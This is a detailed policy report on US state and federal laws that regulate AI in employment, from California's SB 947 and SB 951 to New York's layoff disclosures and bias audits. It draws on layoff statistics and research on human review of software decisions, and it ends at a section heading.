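# Can governments regulate or delay AI in employment, and do national-security ties make delay hard?

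## What governments could restrict, and what counts as success

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in employment governs what employers may do with software that judges workers or does their work. Related proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They would slow how quickly companies build new frontier models or put them on sale. The two overlap because employers buy these companies' products.

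Some governments already regulate AI at work. Several US states have laws on how employers use AI to hire, manage or dismiss people, including a group of bills that California enacted in 2026. Few laws stop an employer from replacing a person with a machine, and those that do cover narrow kinds of work. Members of Congress have proposed binding limits on frontier AI that could hold back a new model, but as of early December 2026 Congress has enacted none.

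### Four targets

A law that restricts AI can aim at any of four activities, and a law aimed at one may leave the other three untouched.

One use of AI that governments could restrict is making decisions about workers. Many employers let software score and reject résumés before a person reads them. Such software is an automated decision system, meaning that its score, ranking or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision about a person. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, that requires companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. The law concerns how employers choose among applicants. Employers can keep the software, and a person still gets the job.

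Using AI in place of workers, as when a call centre hands its customers' calls to a chatbot, puts the job itself at stake. The investment bank Goldman Sachs put employment in US call centres at 39% below its trend, though AI may not account for the whole gap (Infobae, *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos*, 2026). To protect these jobs, a government could require companies to keep a person available to every caller. Such a law addresses displacement, meaning the loss of a job because a machine now does the work, or the loss of an opening that the company would otherwise have filled.

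The remaining two targets are activities of the companies that make the models. A government can restrict release, for instance by making a company wait for a regulator's approval before selling access to a trained model. It can also restrict training, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities, by ordering a company not to start or continue it.

Governments could restrict the development of AI models, which means training and improving them, or their deployment, which means releasing them to the public or using them in a workplace. Only limits on training restrict development. A company barred from releasing a model could still keep it, improve it and, unless the law also forbade this, use it in its own offices. A halt to all training would not affect models already on sale, so a call centre could keep using its chatbot to answer the phone.

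Restrictions also differ in strength. Regulation sets conditions on an activity. For example, the call centre may use a chatbot if the chatbot identifies itself as a machine. Delay postpones the activity for a time or until someone meets a condition, such as passing a safety test. A ban forbids it with no end date. A moratorium is the strictest form of delay, a legally ordered halt for a set time or until a stated condition is met. A company that pauses its own work is not under a moratorium, since it can resume whenever it likes. These categories overlap in practice. A requirement to obtain approval looks like regulation, but it works as a delay while the regulator withholds approval, and as a ban if no applicant can ever qualify.

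Much of the legislation before Congress on AI and jobs restricts none of the four activities. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice the usual maximum, if the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. It would help people after they lost their jobs, without affecting the pace of change. Another bill, from Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues, would tax AI companies on the tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) their customers use, at a rate that rises with unemployment. The tax could slow the adoption of AI by making it more expensive, without forbidding its use.

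### Four tests of feasibility

A legislature can pass a law that then achieves very little, so it helps to judge each kind of restriction on four separate counts.

- Legal authority: the government has the power to make the rule, and the rule can survive a challenge in court. For a US state this includes the risk of pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter.
- Detection and enforcement: a regulator, a court or an affected worker can find out that someone has broken the rule, and the penalty is large enough to change behaviour.
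- Effect on the pace of adoption: employers take up AI more slowly, or use it to replace fewer people, than they would have done without the rule. For frontier AI the equivalent is the pace at which companies train and release models.
- Political durability: the rule outlasts the government that made it, along with the lobbying and the changes in the economy that follow. This weighs most on delays, which do their work only if they hold for their full term.

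Whether a law slowed the adoption of AI is the hardest test to apply, because nobody can observe what employers would have done without the law. The test is irrelevant to some laws, such as a rule against biased hiring software, which can succeed completely even if every employer in the state keeps buying hiring software. But anyone who claims that governments can slow the replacement of workers needs evidence that a law has done so, and a list of enacted statutes doesn't show that.

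One New York measure is within the state's authority but does not delay layoffs. US federal law and some state laws require larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff, known as a WARN notice after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. In 2025 the New York Department of Labor began requiring businesses to disclose on these notices whether a layoff is related to AI. The state runs its own notice system and can decide what a notice must contain. But an employer that answers yes can still lay off the same people on the same day, because the disclosure adds no cost, waiting period or condition.

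New York's disclosure rule has not produced much information about AI-related layoffs either. Giella reports that in the year after the change, no employer filed a WARN notice citing AI. Either AI caused none of those layoffs or employers did not report it, and the state cannot tell which from the blank forms. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, attributes the lack of reports to unclear guidance about what counts as an AI-related layoff and whether employers must answer. Because the rule was a way to gather facts, it did not fail by not slowing layoffs, but it also does not prove that a state can hold back displacement.

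### How many businesses use AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US establishments now use AI, a figure Goldman Sachs took from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and that 28.2% expect to use it within six months. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) had put use at between 17% and 20% of businesses from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. Earlier readings are not comparable with those since November 2025, when the bureau widened its question to cover AI in any business function.

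These percentages count all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by employment. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, but the employment-weighted share was 32%. Use also varies by industry, with computing and publishing firms above 60%, and growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. A rule that exempted small businesses would therefore still reach a good part of the workforce whose employers use AI.

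In the same survey, adoption is now 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. If employers' forecasts can be that far off, it would be hard to detect the effect of a law that shifted adoption by only a point or two by comparing actual adoption with those forecasts.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. According to Giella, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 2.6 times the figure for the same months of 2025. The firm's November report (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*) gives the totals for all reasons.

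| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced job cuts, all reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts for which employers cited AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share of all cuts | about 5% | about 21% |

The rise in the share looks steeper than it should because large cuts to the federal workforce raised the 2025 total. Those cuts don't distort the rise in the number itself.

The monthly figures vary widely. Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, the highest monthly figure since Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking the reason in 2023, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month. The number fell to 1,265 in October and rose to 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). AI probably did not replace thirty times as much work in May as in October, because a few large announcements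 can change the count.

The firm records the employer's stated reason, which can overstate AI's role. Some companies cut staff to free money for AI spending, even though AI hasn't taken over the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has said that whether or not AI replaces individual jobs, the money that paid for them is going to AI. Employers can also be vague about the link. Challenger said in Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) that Procter & Gamble and Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" large cuts to AI. Announced cuts may also be years away. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% runs to 2030.

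Surveys that ask employers directly find a smaller effect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, finds no widespread displacement so far in *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on its own surveys. Infobae reports that 11% of companies using AI had reduced their staff in the past year, against 12% of companies not using it. Only 9% of the AI users that made cuts said AI had played a major role, or about one in a hundred of all companies using AI. These answers are also employers' own accounts, but a company has less reason to present a layoff as modernisation in a survey than when addressing its shareholders.

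The count can also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that disappear without an announcement. A company may freeze hiring or not replace people who leave. Coface, a credit insurer, and the French Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs looked for this in vacancies registered with France's public employment service, as summarised in IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). They compared occupations within the same sector by exposure to AI, a measure of how open an occupation's work is to automation. For every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, vacancies had grown 12.4% less since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. They found similar gaps in Germany and Sweden, and estimated the French shortfall at more than 100,000 vacancies a year. They do not claim to have isolated AI as the cause, but they note that the pattern did not exist before ChatGPT and has grown since.

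Goldman Sachs's model put AI's net drag on US employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, Lichtenberg reports. The Challenger count was more than three times that estimate in May and about a ninth of it in October, so its month-to-month changes are a poor guide to displacement. The total is still small compared with ordinary turnover in the labour market. In the last week of November, 181,000 Americans filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits, more than the number of announced job cuts attributed to AI over eleven months. That was the lowest weekly figure for claims since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday lowered it somewhat. Governments that legislate now are mostly acting on what they expect AI to do to employment.

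### The security question

The companies whose products may displace workers also supply the state with military and intelligence tools. A government that relies on a company's models, or hopes they will keep it ahead of China, has a reason not to slow that company down. Officials may go further and treat AI as a matter of national survival, which gives ordinary political limits and objections less weight. International relations scholars call this securitisation. The reasoning clearly applies to a halt in training, which could deprive the armed forces of a better model. It applies much less obviously to employment rules. For example, a rule that bars an insurer from dismissing a claims clerk solely on a program's recommendation doesn't take a model away from the military or stop a training run. If the security argument applies to such rules at all, it is probably because employers' spending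 on AI helps finance the next model. The strength of that argument depends on how much a given rule would reduce this spending.

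## Rules on using AI to hire, discipline and dismiss workers

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss an employee solely on the output of an automated decision system, much like the rule in the example of the insurer's claims clerk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas also restrict automated employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect or without notifying employees (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

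Governments have enacted conditions on individual decisions more readily than limits on automation, probably because employers can meet these conditions and still run their businesses with as few people as they like. Suppose an insurer buys a model that processes claims, then closes its claims department. Managers made that choice to save money and no software scored the clerks, so SB 947 does not apply. If the insurer instead kept half the clerks and used software to rank them, the law probably would apply to the dismissals. A reviewer would then have to check the software's judgement of each clerk, but half of them would still lose their jobs. (A separate California law, SB 951, deals with notices of layoffs caused by automation.)

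### How SB 947 works

The enacted law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers automated decision systems that are derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and produce scores, recommendations or other simplified outputs that materially affect people. It probably covers a program that flags employees with many absences, but not spam filters, calculators or databases. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that the law applies to public and private employers of any size.

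An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the software. It may never rely solely on the output to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work, a supervisor's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. An employer that does not rely primarily on the output has no duty to corroborate or to notify the employee.

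SB 947 does not define "primarily", and National Law Review expects litigation over its meaning. Employers will have a reason to describe the software as one factor among several. But once someone enforcing the law shows that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause that shifts this burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties concern discipline and termination, so an employer might argue that the burden does not shift in a dismissal case.

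Under SB 947, an employer that relied primarily on software for a decision must give the employee a separate written notice at the same time as the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, state that a person corroborated the output, name someone the employee can contact, and explain that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. SB 947 does not require any warning before the decision or give the employee a right of appeal.

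The civil penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation. California's Labor Commissioner can investigate and issue citations, and both the commissioner and public prosecutors can sue. A court can add punitive damages and legal fees. SB 947 gives employees no separate right to sue, but they may try to use the Private Attorneys General Act, a California law that lets workers pursue penalties for breaches of the Labor Code. A single $500 penalty would have little effect on a large company, so deterrence will depend on repeated violations, punitive damages and legal fees.

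### An employee on protected leave

National Law Review illustrates the law with an example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. If the employee were a warehouse packer who missed fifteen shifts on legally protected medical leave, the timecards would show the absences but not the reason for them.

If the warehouse dismisses the packer automatically, it breaks the law by relying solely on the software. If a human resources officer finds the leave in the personnel file, the officer should conclude that the flag is misleading, and the warehouse cannot use the flag to discipline or dismiss the packer.

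The case is harder if the officer checks only the timecards. SB 947 allows this, because a reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data that the software used. The fifteen absences are real, so the officer confirms the flag and the warehouse dismisses the packer. The packer receives a notice stating that a person corroborated the output, and asks what data the system used. The answer describes timecards but no leave records, which gives the packer grounds for a complaint to the Labor Commissioner.

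SB 947 also forbids using a system to violate employment law, but dismissing someone for taking protected leave was already illegal. The packer's best claim may therefore be under older law. In this case, SB 947 mainly lets the packer find out that software was involved and what it missed.

### What California removed after the 2025 veto

Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected to notice requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also defended customer ratings as a way to reward good employees, and wanted to see how forthcoming state privacy regulations worked before adding new legislation. The text of SB 7, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), differs from the 2026 law.

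| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Notice before use | 30 days for affected workers; notice to job applicants on applying | None |
| List of systems in use | Employer must maintain one | None |
| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the only or primary input | No specific limit |
| Access to data | Copy of the worker's last 12 months of data | Description of the employee's data |
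| Human review | Reviewer examines the output and other relevant information | Reviewer must corroborate the decision; employer may not use an output that fails review |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Shifts to the employer |

Leaving out contractors matters most to app-based workers such as delivery drivers, since a company can end their work by deactivating their accounts. Hiring was also dropped entirely. SB 7 would have required employers to tell applicants about the software, although its ban on relying solely on it never covered hiring.

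SB 947 is narrower than SB 7 but stricter on human review. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted that SB 7 would not have required a reviewer to overturn the software's result. An employer could have looked at contrary evidence and followed the software anyway. SB 947 does not allow this when the reviewer finds the output wrong.

Newsom also signed AB 1883, which bans some uses of AI from January 1, 2027. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. Penalties are up to $500 per violation. The law permits surveillance tools that ensure safety, which National Law Review interprets as a response to opponents who feared losing sensors that detect tired drivers. The EU's AI Act already bans emotion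 recognition at work.

Both California laws contain an exemption for defence work. Under SB 947, it applies where an employer needs an automated decision system to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract on developing aircraft or products for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption covers only those operations. An AI company with a Pentagon contract could not use it to dismiss a receptionist relying only on software output, unless the contract made that necessary. California could therefore accommodate defence contractors and keep the rule for everyone else, which weakens the case for treating workplace protections as a security problem.

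### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool advances 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. City guidance does not require employers to act on a poor result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains.

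Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits, and they found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These counts do not show how many employers broke the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them. The city's rules apply only if a tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among many can decide that it needs no audit, and an outsider who finds no audit on its website can't tell whether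 that decision was right. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. California leaves "primarily" undefined, so employers there could make the same argument, but they would have to prove it if challenged.

The city did little to check employers' answers. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one instance of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 potential instances among the same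 companies. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Enforcement may now be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capabilities. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made automated decisions an early focus, alongside pricing and subscriptions. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul also signed an amendment to state law that expressly allows discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent. If an employer publishes a poor audit and keeps using the tool, a rejected applicant could use the audit as evidence in a lawsuit.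 This gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool, but it may also make them less willing to publish audits.

Local Law 144 may have slowed adoption slightly despite its weak enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether. The article covers particular employers and doesn't estimate how many did so. It also doesn't show that the law preserved jobs, though recruiters may have read more résumés themselves.

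### Whether human review changes decisions

Critics of laws like SB 947 expect human review to become a formality. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first and has other cases waiting may simply approve it. Experiments give this worry some support. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor.

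Other experiments found less deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that reviewers don't treat software as uniquely authoritative, but it is only partly reassuring because people can defer too much to experts as well.

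Supporters of review can reply that participants in an experiment rarely have to answer for a mistake, while an employer under SB 947 does. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in simulated flight tasks made fewer errors from trusting the automated aid when they were held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. A human resources officer who may have to justify a dismissal to the Labor Commissioner has a similar reason to check the personnel file.

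The reply is plausible, but only if the officer expects someone to check. SB 947 does not set a minimum time for review or require the reviewer to be trained. Employers don't have to report how often reviewers reject the software's output, which would be the simplest evidence of whether review is working. If regulators rarely investigate, as in New York's early years, many reviewers will probably approve whatever the software produces.

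### Lawsuits over hiring software

Discrimination lawsuits can cost far more than a $500 penalty. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in 2023, job applicants are suing Workday, which sells hiring software to many employers. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, says he was turned down for more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's platform. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

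If the court accepts the applicants' theory, one judgment could change a product that thousands of employers use. SB 947, by contrast, applies to each employer separately and does not cover hiring. A win for the applicants would require fairer software, but employers could still use it to screen as many people as before.

The proposed federal No Robot Bosses Act would bar employers from relying exclusively on automated systems for employment decisions, including hiring, and would require human oversight and testing for bias.

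## Laws meant to slow the replacement of workers

The rules on automated dismissals do not stop an employer from replacing a whole department with software. To slow such replacement, a government can make employers disclose automation, reserve work for people or tax AI. US states have mostly chosen disclosure, which costs employers the least. Laws that reserve work for people restrict automation more, but they cover only government offices and a few occupations. Taxes on AI remain proposals in Congress.

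### Layoff notices in New York and Connecticut

New York employers must give 90 days' notice of a plant closing or a large layoff, such as one that affects 250 or more full-time employees within 30 days. They disclose AI-related job losses on the notice form by ticking a checkbox for losses related to "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks the box must identify the technology (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

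None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked the box, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which both use AI in their operations.

Connecticut began requiring a similar disclosure on October 1, 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires an employer that sends the state a layoff notice under federal law to disclose whether the layoffs "are related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". The federal law generally applies to employers with at least 100 full-time employees that lay off 50 or more people at one site. "Related to" is broad, so a company that cut staff to pay for AI software might have to answer yes even if no machine took over their work. The section does not specify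 a penalty for a false answer.

The same act orders a University of Connecticut institute to assess the available methods for tracking AI layoffs and recommend what data the state should collect, in a report due by January 1, 2027. Legislators apparently did not expect the layoff notices to be enough to determine how many jobs AI had replaced.

The act's rules on hiring software start later than the act as a whole. Giella gives October 2026 as the start date for the whole act, while Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) gives October 1, 2027 as the date from which employers must tell applicants about the software.

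### California's SB 951

California's WARN law, Cal/WARN, already required 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, a closure or a long-distance relocation. SB 951 adds to what the notice must contain. If the layoff is happening "in whole or in substantial part" because AI or other automation is replacing jobs, the employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. It must also list the number of jobs it is cutting for this reason, their occupations and locations, the job functions it will automate and the type of technology it will use. California's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total each quarter.

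Cal/WARN applies to sites that have employed 75 or more people in the past year, and it defines a mass layoff as the layoff of 50 or more employees within 30 days. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that SB 951 leaves the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. SB 951 therefore doesn't delay layoffs any longer than Cal/WARN already did.

If an employer fails to give notice, employees can sue for up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, and the employer risks a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. SB 951 adds no separate penalty for an employer that gives notice on time but doesn't mention AI. A court might treat such a notice as defective, but the employee would first have to show that automation played a substantial part, and the law doesn't define "substantial". An employer could also stay below the threshold by laying off 45 people in January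 and 45 in March.

Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced a much stronger bill. The table compares that first version, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), with the law Newsom signed on September 30, 2026.

| | As introduced | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days, as for other mass layoffs |
| Smallest job loss covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 layoffs within 30 days at a covered site |
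| Contractors | Notice before ending contracts because of technology | No notice |
| Reduced or ended hiring | Employer must notify the state and local bodies | No notice; the state must write one report |
| Protection during the notice period | No discharge, at employers with more than 100 workers | None beyond the notice itself |
| Other jobs at the company | Right of first bid, at employers with more than 100 workers | None |

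If an insurer with 500 staff at one site replaced 30 claims clerks with software, the bill as introduced would have given the clerks three months' notice and the first chance at other vacancies. The signed law does not require the insurer to file a notice.

Legislators weakened the bill in stages. By late June they had cut the notice period to 60 days and raised the threshold to 50 layoffs. That version covered only layoffs that AI had caused "in whole", so almost any employer could avoid it by citing a second reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) proposed the broader wording that became law and moved the layoff rules into Cal/WARN. The final amendments removed the duty to report an end to hiring. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it.

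Employers must comply with SB 951 from January 1, 2027. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) sets no start date, and a California statute without one normally takes effect on January 1 of the following year. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) also gives January 1, 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but that date probably comes from SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day.

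The state may not be ready by January. The Employment Development Department estimated that an earlier version of the law would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. It also warned that the necessary computer changes could make a January start infeasible, according to the California Legislature's May fiscal analysis, *SB 951* (2026). The final law gives the department fewer notices to handle, which should make the deadline easier to meet.

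### Bills that would require regular reports

New York's legislature passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to publicly traded companies of any size. Each year they would have to estimate how many employees they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many had gained or lost hours because of it. They would also have to report jobs they had decided not to refill. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to report at up to $500 a day. Governor Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

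US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the data. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is co-leading the House version, says the bill would also produce data on hiring and retraining. A separate draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add requirements for federal layoff notices when AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff.

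None of these bills would make an employer wait longer or keep anyone on. They could still support later restrictions, because a legislature needs some way to measure displacement in order to limit or tax it.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Suppose a company in California with 1,000 support staff buys AI tools and stops hiring. Over two years, 200 people resign or retire and software takes over their work, but the company dismisses nobody. Even if these departures counted as layoffs, there would be about eight a month, far below SB 951's threshold of 50 within 30 days. Before SB 951 passed, Reuters (2026) noted that some changes may fall outside Cal/WARN's triggers even when their combined effect is large.

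The table shows whether the company would have to report the lost jobs under each measure, assuming it also met that measure's rules on size and location.

| Measure | Status | Would the company report the 200 jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | In force | No, because it laid nobody off |
| Connecticut layoff notice | In force | No, for the same reason |
| SB 951, as signed | Starts January 2027 | No |
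| SB 951, as introduced | Not enacted in this form | Yes, if AI caused the cut in hiring |
| AI Labor Information Act | Passed; unsigned in early September 2026 | Yes, as an estimate |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Proposed | Probably |

SB 951 requires the Employment Development Department to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. The department may recommend a public notice when employers permanently stop hiring for an occupation because of AI, but a summary of existing research would satisfy the law.

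California has also announced a public tracker of AI-related unemployment based on unemployment insurance claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). The tracker would probably miss these jobs too, because people who retire or leave for another job don't usually claim benefits. Applicants whom the company would otherwise have hired lose out, and they may never know the jobs existed.

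Even if the company had to report the 200 jobs, it would still decide how many of them AI had replaced. Suppose its sales also fell, and managers believe they would have left 100 of the jobs empty anyway. If the law counts only jobs lost entirely because of AI, they could report 100, or none if they say weak sales influenced every decision. New York's bill covers jobs left unfilled "in full or in part" because of AI, so they might have to report all 200. An inspector could read the company's emails and budgets, but these would not show how many people it would have hired without the software.

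Employers also have reasons to give different answers to different audiences. The Assembly committee cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders". Employers have no such incentive on a government form, where their answer could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. This may partly explain why employers cite AI in so many announced job cuts but in none of New York's notices.

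An earlier version of SB 951 would have let anyone report an employer to the Labor Commissioner with supporting documents such as executives' public statements, shareholder reports or filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). The commissioner could then have examined the company's books. This would have made it riskier for a company to credit AI when speaking to investors but leave it out of a notice, though it would not have settled how many jobs AI replaced. The signed law contains no such procedure.

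### Public jobs that software may not take over

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government (LOADinG) Act restricts automation far more directly than any layoff-notice requirement. It forbids most public employers in the state from using automated systems in ways that displace employees, reduce their pay or take over their current duties. The ban on taking over duties applies even if nobody loses a job or wages. If the employer in the attrition example were a New York county, it would probably break the law by moving its employees' duties to software.

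*New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical account from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, traces how the law changed. Legislators introduced it in June 2023 as a bill on the transparency and accountability of government AI, and added the job protections late. After it became law in 2024, three rounds of amendments extended these protections from state agencies to school districts, public universities and local governments, and repealed the accountability rules before those rules took effect.

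The Manhattan Institute argues that the law prevents almost any productivity gain from AI in government, and that unions can use it to challenge or delay new systems. It expects slower adoption and a more expensive public sector, but no one has yet measured how many projects the law has stopped. The law doesn't depend on an employer's stated motives. A union needs to show that software now does something its members used to do, which is much easier than proving why a company stopped hiring. Agencies can presumably still use AI for work that none of their employees has been doing.

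Connecticut's 2026 act contains a narrower version that, like the LOADinG Act, covers only public employers. It bars state employers from using AI to impair the rights of employees covered by union contracts, for example by cutting their wages or taking over their duties, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*.

### Private work that the law reserves for people

In the private sector, laws that reserve work for humans usually protect patients, students or shoppers as well as employees. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for scheduling, notes and other support, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.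 The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a company could try to market its chatbot as a wellness product.

Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, forbids companies to offer AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, or to claim that their AI can provide it. Penalties run up to $15,000. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work. Both states' laws protect only mental health care and the people licensed to provide it, so a clinic in either state could automate its billing office and dismiss the clerks.

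An Illinois law on community colleges works similarly. It requires a qualified person to teach each course and forbids colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction, but lets teachers use it to support their work. The law does not limit class sizes, so a college could use AI for marking and tutoring, give each teacher more students and employ fewer teachers.

Long Beach, California, set a staffing ratio for self-checkout in a 2025 ordinance. Large grocery and drug stores must have one employee for every three self-checkout stations, keep at least one ordinary checkout open and limit self-checkout customers to 15 items. A ratio is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the stations and the staff. Some supermarkets responded by closing their self-checkout lanes, but the rule may not have increased total employment, because a store can cut staff elsewhere or sell more online.

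California's legislature passed similar bills for trucks in 2023 and 2024, which would have required a trained person on board autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Newsom vetoed both. Paying that person would have removed much of the financial reason to automate the truck, so the bills were closer to a ban on driverless freight than to a safety requirement.

### Union contracts

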